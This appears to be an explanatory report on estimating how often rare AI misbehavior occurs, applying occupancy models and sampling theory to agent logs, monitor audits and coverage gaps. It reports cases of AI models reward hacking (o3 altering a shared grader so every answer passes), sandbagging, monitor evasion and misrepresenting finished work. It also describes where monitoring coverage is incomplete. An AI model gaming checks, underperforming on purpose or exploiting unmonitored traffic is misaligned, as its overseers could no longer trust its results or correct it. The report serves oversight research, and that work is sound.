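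The choice of clips to check also had a large effect on the estimates. At a threshold of 0.01, the Miller model with certain and uncertain detections estimated occupancy at 97% when people checked the highest-scoring clips and 16% when they checked random ones. Katsis and colleagues suggest that checking only top clips biases this model's estimate of the false alarm rate. The two-method version was less sensitive to the choice of clips because its checks help show which sites are occupied.

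Some of the more complex models were hard to fit. The Kéry and Royle score model and the model based on the number of flags both failed to give stable results when the researchers added checked clips. This is discouraging, since checked clips should make estimation easier.

The researchers recommend having people check the classifier's top candidates, then fitting the standard model. Their recommendation is more persuasive because two of them, Rhinehart and Kitzes, had helped develop one of the competing score models. People listened to the top clip from each of ten days at every site, a total of 580 clips or about 39 minutes of sound, and confirmed monkeys at 21 sites. When they listened to the same number of random clips, they confirmed monkeys at 5 sites.

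The method works because people remove the false alarms and the occupancy model corrects for the misses. The classifier's scores don't need to be accurate probabilities, as long as clips with monkeys usually score higher than clips without them. Moving the threshold from 0.77 to 0.95 changed the estimate from checked clips by less than one point, since most confirmed clips scored above 0.95.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the reference figure came partly from high-scoring clips, so both it and the recommended method could have missed monkeys that the classifier consistently scored low. Second, the conditions made checking easier, because howler monkeys are loud, the classifier was good, and more than half the sites had monkeys. Katsis and colleagues say that checking would take much more time with a weaker classifier or a species that is harder to detect, and that models for false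 alarms may then be the better option.

### AI auditors reading agent logs

Hall and Thompson tested language models as auditors of AI agents in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). They used transcripts from *MALT* (2025), a collection that the AI evaluation nonprofit METR built to test monitors. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a system for solving programming problems. It found that it shared a software library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every answer would pass. All the auditors flagged this.

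With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, says GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

That ratio depends on how common the misbehavior is. With a sensitivity of 98% and a false alarm rate of 5%, it corresponds to a prevalence of about 3%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same auditor would raise about 102,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real cases it caught.

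Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable where nearly every case must be caught, but "extremely useful" for assessing how common misbehavior is. This is reasonable for common misbehavior, but a 5% false alarm rate makes it impractical to estimate the prevalence of rare behavior this way. The auditor would flag 5.09% of sessions if the prevalence were 0.1% and 5.00% if it were zero. To tell these apart reliably, we would need to know the false alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, which would take more than a million sessions labeled as free of misbehavior.

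MALT is far too small for that. It contains 10,919 transcripts, but people confirmed only 1,014 of them as benign. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on those 1,014, its false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which is three times the prevalence in the example. Another 8,229 transcripts are presumed benign, and METR estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. That would be nearly 500 errors, too many for measuring a false alarm rate near 0.1%.

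The high catch rates may not hold in ordinary traffic either. METR found its 103 natural examples of reward hacking partly by searching for unusual scores and for words such as "cheating" and "hack", which favors conspicuous cases. Most of the sandbagging examples came from models that METR had instructed to sandbag. METR also warns that the share of misbehavior in the collection is not a meaningful estimate of how often it happens.

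More readings by AI can be expensive too. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis when it investigated a hack of the website Hugging Face by AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the AI models it used for the analysis, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Five readings by the same model might well all make that mistake.

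### How many sessions people need to read

When a behavior is rare, people can accomplish far more by checking flagged sessions than by labeling random ones. The next table uses the million-session example with five readings and includes the 500 innocent sessions that look suspicious on every reading.

| Approach | Sessions people read | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Royle–Link model alone | 0 | Estimates 0.15% instead of 0.1% |
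| Prior from earlier tests | 0 new | Depends on how closely those tests match the traffic |
| Calibration on random innocent sessions | About 200,000 | Finds about 100 of the 500 suspicious sessions |
| Checking every session with a flag | About 5,000 | Removes false alarms, leaving the model to estimate misses |
| Checking 300 of the sessions with two or more flags | 300 | Estimates 0.1%, interval about 0.09% to 0.11% |

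About 1,370 sessions would have two or more flags, and roughly a third of those would be false alarms. Checking a random 300 of them gives a good estimate of that proportion. The confirmed cases also show how often a real case gets several flags, so the analyst can estimate how many real cases got one flag or none and add them to the count. A score model could reduce the checking by ranking the flags, but it would still need labels for flags with high scores.

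The method recommended for the monkeys would need adapting. People can't check the top ten messages in each of a million sessions, but each site could be a customer instead of a session. With 1,000 customers over four weeks, people could read each customer's highest-scoring session each week, or 4,000 sessions in all. This would give the share of customers affected rather than the share of sessions.

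The estimate from 300 sessions assumes that real cases are about equally easy to detect. If there were also 1,000 subtle cases, each with a 5% chance of a flag per reading, only about 23 would get two or more flags, so the estimate would hardly change. About 200 would get exactly one. Reading 300 of the sessions with a single flag would turn up about 22 real cases, instead of the 6 expected without the subtle ones. A team that has time to read 600 sessions should therefore choose half of them from those with a single flag, even though nearly all of those are false alarms.

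## How to choose the sample when the behavior is rare

A random sample contains few cases of a rare behavior, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose carefully which sessions to run its detector on and how many times. With 3,000 runs, it could check 1,500 sessions twice each or 300 sessions ten times each. It could also check suspicious sessions more often than ordinary ones, as long as it corrects for this afterwards.

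### More sessions or more readings of each?

MacKenzie and Royle (2005), in *Designing occupancy studies*, give a formula for the precision of an occupancy estimate. If each of n sites gets T surveys, the variance of the estimate in large samples is

var(ψ̂) = (ψ/n) × [(1 − ψ) + (1 − p\*) / (p\* − Tp(1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹)],

where p\* = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ is the chance of at least one detection at an occupied site. Without the fraction, this would be the ordinary variance of a proportion. The fraction is the cost of missed detections. Its numerator is the chance that every survey of an occupied site fails, and its denominator is the chance of two or more detections. The estimate is therefore poor when surveys miss many sites and few sites have the repeat detections needed to work out how many.

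The table applies the formula to 3,000 readings with ψ = 0.1 and p = 0.3.

| Readings per site | Sites | Occupied sites with at least one detection | Standard error of ψ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1,500 | 51% | 0.021 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 66% | 0.016 |
| 5 | 600 | 83% | 0.014 |
| 10 | 300 | 97% | 0.018 |

With two readings, the detector misses half of the occupied sites and finds only 9% of them twice. With ten, it misses very few, but the sample contains only about 30 occupied sites. Five readings is best, though four or six are almost as good.

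The best number of surveys per site depends mainly on p, the probability that one survey detects the species at an occupied site. When occupancy (ψ) is 0.1, the best number falls from 14 at p = 0.1 to two at p = 0.6 or more. It also rises with occupancy. At p = 0.3, it goes from five at ψ = 0.1 to ten at ψ = 0.9. MacKenzie and Royle therefore advise surveying more sites less intensively when a species is rare. Only occupied sites provide information about p, and most repeat surveys for a rare species go to empty sites.

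These 3,000 readings would be nearly useless for a behavior that occurs in 0.1% of sessions, because 600 sessions would usually contain one case or none. Matching the relative precision of the best row would take about 65,000 sessions with five readings each, or roughly 324,000 readings. Like the basic model, the formula also assumes equal detection and no false alarms.

### Repeating only after a detection

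In a removal design, ecologists save readings by no longer surveying a site once they detect the species there. MacKenzie and Royle found this more efficient than the standard design for common species, but generally less efficient when the species occupies less than about 30% of sites. Stopping early saves few readings when most sites are empty, and it loses the repeat detections at occupied sites.

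Specht, Reich and colleagues (2017), in *Occupancy surveys with conditional replicates*, proposed the reverse for rare species, which is to survey each site once and repeat only where the first survey detects something. With the same 3,000 readings, a team could read about 2,360 sessions once, then read each of the roughly 71 sessions with a detection nine more times. The standard error would be 0.013, slightly lower than before. The gain is much larger at a prevalence of 0.1%, where about 179,000 readings would give the same precision as the 324,000 above.

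People should check the first flags before anyone runs repeats, because at a specificity of 0.999 those flags would include about 180 false alarms and 53 real cases.

This design measures p only on cases that the first reading caught, which are easier to detect than average. If half the cases have a detection probability of 0.5 and half have 0.05, the design's estimate is 60% of the true total, however many repeats it uses. Reading every session five times would give 63%, only slightly better in this example.

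### Reading suspicious sessions more often

Another approach is to sample more heavily where cases are likely. *A two-phase sampling design for increasing detections of rare species* (2012) describes surveys that put more effort into areas where a model predicts more animals. Uneven sampling can bias an estimate badly unless the analyst knows each unit's chance of selection. With that information, the analyst can divide each case found by its chance of selection, so a case with a 1-in-10 chance counts as ten.

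Suppose a million sessions contain 1,000 real cases, and people can read 2,000 sessions. A filter that takes little compute marks 10,000 of the million as suspicious, for example because a test file disappeared.

| | Suspicious | Other |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Real cases | 800 | 200 |
| Sessions people read | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases they find, on average | 80 | 0.2 |
| Each case found counts as | 10 | 990 |

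The estimate is right on average, since 80 × 10 plus 0.2 × 990 is about 1,000. But in roughly four samples out of five, readers find no cases in the second group, and the estimate is about 800. If they find one case there, the estimate rises to about 1,790, because that one session adds 990, more than the 80 suspicious cases combined.

Weighted sampling still lowers the standard error, from 0.071 percentage points for 2,000 sessions chosen at random to 0.045. The best split is to read only about 320 suspicious sessions and 1,680 others, which lowers it to 0.038. Most of the uncertainty is about the 200 cases that the filter missed, so extra reading helps most among the sessions that it didn't mark as suspicious.

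The filter doesn't have to be accurate for the estimate to be right on average, but every session must have some chance of selection. If people read only suspicious sessions, nothing in their data would reveal the other 200 cases. MacKenzie and Royle warn of a related error, in which a study limited to places where a species once lived will show an apparent trend even when overall occupancy is stable. A company that followed only customers with a past incident could likewise see incidents decline for reasons unrelated to its fixes.

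### Weighted sampling at Pinterest

Pinterest's system, described by Dobi and colleagues, uses weighted sampling every day. Each item's weight is

views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε).

The risk score comes from the company's existing safety models and affects only which items enter the sample. The estimate then divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection. The small constant ε gives items with very low scores some chance of selection. In production, ν and γ are both 1. Using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas.

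Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the 95% interval about 46% narrower. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with very large weights largely determined each estimate.

Pinterest monitors this with the effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is each sampled item's weight in the estimate. At γ = 4, it was only about 1% of the number of labels. Other problems may not show up in the effective sample size. When the researchers made the risk score much less accurate, the sample contained fewer violations, which widened the interval by 63% but hardly changed the effective sample size. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of positives. The system flags an estimate when a few heavily weighted positives dominate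 it, and experts review the most influential items if an alert follows.

The labels used to measure the detector's errors must come from the same weighted design. In the million-session example, suppose a language model replaces the human readers and falsely flags 2% of the suspicious sessions that lack the behavior and 0.05% of the other sessions that lack it. Its false alarm rate is then 0.07% over all traffic but 0.98% in the sample, where half the sessions are suspicious. Correcting the weighted flagged rate with the 0.98% figure would give a prevalence estimate far below zero. Dobi and colleagues avoid this error by drawing validation items from the same sample and giving them the same weights.

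### What an empty search shows

The rule of three limits only the rate of cases that the detector would have caught. If it catches each case with probability s, that rate is s times the prevalence, so after n sessions with no detections the upper limit on the prevalence itself is about

3/(ns).

For a million sessions, the upper limit is 3 per million if the detector misses nothing, 5 per million at a sensitivity of 0.6, and 15 per million at a sensitivity of 0.2. The limit still holds when the detector catches some kinds of cases more often than others, as long as the sensitivity used is the average over real cases. A sensitivity measured on blatant examples will make the limit too low.

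If the errors in the two readings were independent, reading all million sessions a second time would raise the sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.84 and lower the upper limit on the rate to 3.6 per million. Reading another million sessions instead would lower the limit to 2.5 per million. When the goal is to show that a behavior is rare, rereading sessions makes sense only if there are no new ones to read.

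The limit also requires people to check every flag and reject the false alarms. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead proposes calculating the flagged rate that the highest acceptable prevalence would produce, then testing whether the actual flagged rate is lower. If a detector has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a team can show that a behavior occurs in fewer than 0.1% of sessions by showing that the flagged rate is below 0.16%. If the behavior never occurs, the flagged rate will be 0.1%. Distinguishing between these two rates with a 5% chance of error in either direction takes about 39,000 sessions, even if the team knows the detector's sensitivity and false alarm rate exactly. If people check the flags, 5,000 sessions are enough, with about five false alarms to read.

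Small tests show very little about rare behavior. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model which fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure. A model that fails half as often has a 77% chance, so a clean result is very weak evidence for the lower rate.

Sampling more heavily from high-risk units can reduce the number of samples needed. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)* gives an example in which one group of deer is five times as likely to be infected as the rest. To have a 40% chance of detecting the disease at a prevalence of 1%, inspectors need 50 samples if 10% come from that group, but only 17 if 80% do. If the risk were actually the same in both groups, 17 samples would have only about a 15% chance of detecting it. A wrong assumption about risk can therefore make the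 conclusion wrong, whereas a poor filter in weighted sampling only makes the estimate less precise.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Teams usually check results as they arrive and decide then whether to stop, rather than fixing the sample size in advance. This makes an ordinary 95% limit wrong more than 5% of the time. Suppose the true rate is exactly the one a team hopes to rule out. The team stops if it has seen no cases by the sample size the rule of three requires. If it has seen one, it continues until the 95% limit for one case is low enough, and so on. If it is willing to continue through as many as three cases, its chance of wrongly ruling out the true rate rises from 5% to about 11%.

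Sequential tests account for checking the data repeatedly. In a 2026 conference paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible rates after every session. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000, the hoped-for rate is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of error is 5% in each direction. The team stops and accepts the lower rate when the data are 19 times as likely under that rate as under the limit. This takes about 3,270 sessions if no case appears, and each case adds about 2,560.

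If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, this test needs about 4,000 sessions on average, compared with about 6,300 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report reductions in sample size of up to 40%. They also found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were too small to support their claims. Testing many behaviors at once requires more sessions. With 20 behaviors and a 5% chance of any error, dividing that 5% equally among them raises the upper bound on each behavior's rate, when no cases are observed in n sessions, from 3/n to about 6/n.

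These calculations assume that the detector catches every case. If its sensitivity is 0.6, the test has to rule out a detected rate of 0.6 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, so all the sample sizes grow by two-thirds.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses another approach, which resembles betting, to limit the chance that the next session will contain a previously unseen type of failure. An imaginary gambler starts with capital of 1 and bets that this chance is below u. A session without a new type multiplies the capital by 1 + λu, and a session with one multiplies it by 1 + λ(u − 1), where λ is the size of the bet. If the chance is still at least u, the bets don't favor the gambler, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore stop testing whenever the capital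 reaches 20 and conclude that the chance is below u.

With λ = 1 and u = 0.001, the capital reaches 20 after 2,997 clean sessions, about the number the rule of three gives. But a single new failure would reduce the capital by 99.9%. With smaller bets, the capital falls less after a failure but grows more slowly, so Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes. They also average over starting points, because early sessions contain many new failures.

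They tested the method on coding sessions from SWE-chat, the public collection that Zhang also used. They needed 3,045 sessions on average, each with a label treated as correct, to show that the chance of a new type of failure was below 10%. A version that used an imperfect automatic judge and checked only some of its labels needed 896 correct labels but had to process 8,943 sessions. That version is valid only if every real failure has some chance of being checked, including those the judge labels harmless. A 10% limit is also far above the rates that matter for rare behavior.

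Some methods that allow sampling to stop at any time give margins of error too wide to be useful when the behavior is rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a margin that holds at every sample size but is the same for common and rare events. Even with no cases found, it would take about 3.4 million outputs to bring the upper limit on the rate down to 0.1%.

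*Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, European guidance on animal disease, points out that a single positive result cannot show that prevalence is above a threshold, even though a survey with all negative results can show that it is below.

### Many sessions from one user

All these sample sizes assume independent sessions, but one user's sessions tend to resemble each other. Veterinary researchers have the same problem with cows from one herd. The usual correction is the design effect,

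D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of sessions per user and ρ measures how alike one user's sessions are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. Dividing the number of sessions by D gives the effective sample size.

Suppose a million sessions come from 10,000 users with 100 sessions each, and ρ is 0.05. D is then 5.95, so the sample carries about as much information as 168,000 independent sessions, and the upper limit after a search that finds no cases rises from 3 per million to about 18. The limit rises further if some users have many more sessions than others. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a version of the formula for groups of unequal size. If the standard deviation of sessions per user is twice the average, D rises to about 26 and the limit to about 78 per million. Kaur cautions that calculating such a limit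 from an effective sample size is only an approximation, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

A team can avoid much of this by reading a few sessions from each of many users, then weighting each user by their total number of sessions.

Replies to the same prompt are also clustered. Kaur cites a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude 2 model 328 prompts and sampled five replies to each. Anthropic reported that four prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, but readers can't calculate the rate per reply because the report doesn't give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640.

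### Behavior too rare to sample

If a behavior occurs once in 10 million sessions, researchers would have to run a detector with a sensitivity of 0.6 on about 50 million sessions to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. They have looked for ways to estimate such rates from much smaller samples. In early work from 2024, Wu and Hilton estimated how often a model would produce one particular token (a word or part of a word) across an artificial distribution of prompts. They needed no detector because a program can recognize a token exactly, but few kinds of misbehavior consist of a single token.

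Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest prompts. They convert each prompt's probability q of producing the behavior to a score, −log(−log q). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

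For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts has a q of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Extending the line gives about 0.2% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. A team that had never seen the behavior in 1,000 prompts would still expect 100,000 prompts to include one that produces it fairly often.

The team tested this on prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Such a forecast is useful as a warning but much too rough for a published rate, and it assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones.

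Instead of using a detector, most of these experiments calculated the probability that the model would write a fixed sentence or keyword, which a program can do without generating any replies. This almost eliminates false alarms about what the model wrote, but it misses the same behavior when the model words it differently. No fixed sentence obviously corresponds to deleting a test and hiding the deletion. Using a language-model judge instead would reintroduce false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of replies, even a prompt that never produced the behavior would appear to have a q of 0.1%.

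Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to the model's replies in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activity to make bad replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each bad reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original model misbehaves in 1 of 10,000 replies to a prompt and the altered one in half of them. Of 500 altered replies, about 250 are bad, with an average weight of 0.0002. Their weights total 0.05, which divided by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. As with the sessions outside the suspicious group, one unusual case can ruin the estimate. A bad reply that both versions are equally likely to write has a weight of 1 and would by itself add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, twenty times the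 true rate. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the altered model close to the original, for instance by switching back to the original partway through a reply.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Most of the tests used harmful requests, but some measured flattery and invented facts in replies to harmless questions, which are closer to unsolicited behavior. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts.

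With enough samples, importance sampling gives the rate at which the judge would flag the original model's replies, so the judge's errors remain in the estimate. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 replies, the estimate will be about eleven times too high. False alarms can also inflate results from ordinary repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests and report that Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. With that many samples, a judge with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved.

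The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside researchers don't have for most leading models. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from fairly small models that don't reason before answering. They describe how to extend it to longer conversations by multiplying the probability ratios from every turn. In agent runs with hundreds of steps, that product could vary enormously from run to run, and the estimate might again depend almost entirely on a few runs.

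## What can be estimated without full access to the logs

Every method described so far estimates a rate only for sessions the analyst can sample. If a session leaves no log, or the analyst isn't allowed to open it, even a perfect detector gives no information about that session. Outside researchers have the hardest task because they can't see most of the traffic.

### Limits on the overall rate

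Write c for coverage, counted in sessions, and r for the rate of the behavior in the sessions that the detector can read. At one extreme, none of the other sessions contain the behavior. At the other, all of them do. The overall rate therefore lies between

cr and cr + (1 − c).

With r = 0.1% and c = 94%, the limits are 0.094% and about 6.1%. The upper limit is roughly sixty times the observed rate but hardly depends on that rate, since it would still be 6% if the detector had found nothing. Reading more logged sessions makes r more precise but doesn't narrow the six-point gap between the limits.

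Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used this reasoning early in the pandemic. By April 6, 2020, only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested. Without any assumption about the rest, the possible infection rates covered a range at least 99.5 percentage points wide. They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested people, which was reasonable because testing sites usually required symptoms or contact with a known case. This assumption narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

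Much of the remaining width came from errors in the test. Manski and Molinari allowed that 10% to 40% of people with negative results might have been infected, and their assumption extended that uncertainty to everyone who wasn't tested. By their formula, a test that missed no infections would have lowered the upper limit to about 20%. An analyst working with AI logs should likewise correct r for missed cases before using it to set a limit on the rate in unseen sessions.

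The pandemic assumption is harder to defend for AI. Testing sites looked for sick people, but companies don't usually choose which sessions to log by looking for misbehavior. Unlogged sessions may come from unusual setups, where a model meets more obstacles and has more reason to work around them. A weaker assumption is that the behavior is at most k times as common in unseen sessions as in seen ones. The upper limit is then

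cr + (1 − c)kr.

At 94% coverage and r = 0.1%, the upper limit is 0.15% for k = 10 and 0.69% for k = 100. An analyst can also calculate how different the unseen sessions would have to be to change a decision. For the overall rate to be double the observed rate, the behavior would have to be nearly 18 times as common in the unseen sessions as in the observed ones at 94% coverage, but only five times as common at 75%.

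A small sample of the missing traffic helps far more than any of these assumptions. A company can collect one by recording a random part of the traffic it doesn't currently log. If people read 300 of those sessions and find no cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the rate in that traffic. This lowers the upper limit on the overall rate from 6.1% to about 0.15%, provided the readers miss no cases.

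### Coverage at OpenAI

In March 2026 OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from bespoke or local setups. In October METR published estimates of how much of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). The estimates were 99.2% for traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and roughly 75% to 94% for other agent traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5.

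The next table shows what each level of coverage would mean for a behavior with an observed rate of 0.1%.

| Coverage | Lower limit | Upper limit, no assumption | Upper limit if at most 10 times as common in unseen sessions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.9% | 0.100% | 0.20% | 0.101% |
| 99.2% | 0.099% | 0.90% | 0.107% |
| 94% | 0.094% | 6.1% | 0.154% |
| 75% | 0.075% | 25.1% | 0.325% |

Coverage of 99.2% leaves eight times as much traffic unseen as coverage of 99.9%, but the difference between these figures isn't evidence that coverage fell. METR's estimates describe the system on and before July 21, when OpenAI was already changing it, and the March figure is at least four months older. "Internal coding traffic" may not mean the same thing as Codex traffic, and traffic that is eligible for monitoring is not necessarily monitored. The March figure also doesn't cover the other agent traffic,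 where METR's estimate was lowest and least certain.

To use the limits above for a rate per session, an analyst needs to know the share of sessions that are monitored. Rein and Kaufman say they aim to estimate the share of agents' inference, the computing that runs the models, that OpenAI monitors. These two shares can differ a lot. If unmonitored sessions used a tenth as much computing on average as monitored ones, and 6% of the computing was unmonitored, about 39% of the sessions would be unmonitored.

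### Who is missing from published rates

Published rates usually cover less traffic than a company monitors. In addition to the exclusions listed earlier, Williams and colleagues left Codex and employees' conversations out of their ChatGPT study. They studied only the GPT-5 models that reason before answering.

These groups probably differ from the users who remain. People may opt out of data sharing, or choose a temporary chat, because they have something sensitive to discuss. Enterprise customers often connect a model to their own files and software, where it can do more damage than in a chat. Developers' programs may act on a model's output before anyone reads it, so an early mistake can affect many later steps. When a conversation includes an attached document, the model can misquote it.

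The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because business customers may write clearer instructions than casual users or give the model fewer permissions. The direction probably depends on the behavior, so applying the same adjustment to all behaviors would make little sense.

Leaving some groups out of the measurement can also hide a trend. Suppose a behavior occurs in 0.05% of consumer sessions and 0.5% of enterprise sessions, and the company measures only consumer sessions. If enterprise use grows from 20% to 40% of sessions, the overall rate rises from 0.14% to 0.23%, but the published rate stays at 0.05%. Reweighting the consumer sessions can correct this only if some of them are similar enough to enterprise sessions to stand in for them.

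### Replaying public chats

Outsiders without access to a company's private conversations can run a deployment simulation by replaying public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymized chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of flagged replies with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

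The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the conversations came from recent private data. If a behavior was flagged in 0.1% of replayed chats, an error of 2.44 would mean its actual flagged rate was about 0.04% or 0.24%. The replays also predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old, but it is weak support for choosing between two similar models.

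Most outsiders also can't see a model's chain of thought, which OpenAI's graders normally read when they look for misalignment. For the misalignment categories, the average error in the WildChat test was 3.1-fold when the graders couldn't see the reasoning and 2.5-fold when they could, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115).

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post covering five models, gives similar averages of 4.0 and 3.6. But hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, in which a model sounds more certain than it is, perhaps because the model's doubts may appear only in its reasoning. The small average loss of accuracy is therefore a poor guide to behaviors that depend on what the model knew or intended.

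Some errors were also much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of about 11. For a predicted rate of 0.1%, that range runs from 0.009% to 1.1%.

Predictions were worst for agent-related behaviors, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. WildChat contains little agentic use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large for six agent-related categories as for the others. Those six make up most of the misalignment categories, whose average error was only 3.6-fold, so the two figures must come from different calculations. A few extreme ratios, from categories with almost no cases on one side of the ratio, could explain the 37.

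An outsider would probably do somewhat worse than OpenAI did. OpenAI ran the replays through the same safety system as its real traffic, while an outsider may have access only to the model, without ChatGPT's standing instructions and filters. OpenAI could also calculate the errors only because it knew the real flagged rates, which are private. Williams and colleagues caution that WildChat may predict OpenAI's models better than other companies', because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations. As with OpenAI's own forecasts, a close match doesn't show that the flags were correct.

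Public chats let researchers compare companies on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of them to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behavior. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, which uses invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts. If so, the agreement is little evidence about rare and serious faults. A sample of 10,000 replies would also usually miss a behavior that occurs once in 100,000.

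### Sessions that developers publish

For coding agents, outsiders can study real sessions instead of replays. *SWE-chat* (2026), the public collection used in two studies described earlier, contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 code repositories. Over 6,600 include the model's reasoning. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and left in public repositories.

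Researchers can apply all the earlier methods to these sessions. They can estimate the prevalence within the collection quite well by running several detectors, checking the flags and reading a random sample of the unflagged sessions. But the collection covers a tiny share of all coding-agent traffic. With c near zero, the limits on the overall rate are close to 0% and 100%, and any narrower range depends on an assumption about developers who don't publish their sessions.

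There are reasons to doubt that they are similar. SWE-chat's developers chose to record their sessions publicly, and its creators warn that such early adopters may not represent other users. SpecStory sessions are available only if a developer left the files in a public repository, and developers might avoid doing that after an embarrassing failure. Zhang found severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat but almost none in Transluce's own sessions. That gap is much larger than sampling error could explain, so estimates can depend heavily on whose sessions a study includes.

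These collections also provide less information than the same number of independent sessions would. SWE-chat has about 25 sessions per repository. If sessions from the same repository are even slightly correlated (ρ = 0.05), its 18,000 sessions provide about as much information as 8,000 independent ones, and less if a few repositories supply most of the sessions.

### Incident reports have no denominator

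Public incident reports can reveal behavior in traffic that no researcher could sample. They are good evidence that something can happen, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from or how many similar cases went unreported. The expected number of reports is

sessions × rate × chance that a case becomes a report.

If reports double, the behavior may have become twice as common, people may be using the model twice as much, or journalists may be paying more attention, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

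The last factor is itself a product of the pass rates at several steps. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six. Someone must be able to detect the harm and recognize it as an AI failure. A record must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then collect the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each step, about 1.6% would reach the database. If 60% passed each step, 4.7% would, so a modest improvement at every step would triple the count without any change in AI behavior.

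Some incidents also pass these steps much more easily than others. According to the same paper, incidents involving dramatic, novel harm to English-speaking individuals are the most likely to be included. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, likewise warns that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies because they depend on media coverage. The study links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That could reflect OpenAI's models, their very large number of users, or the number of reporters who write about them.

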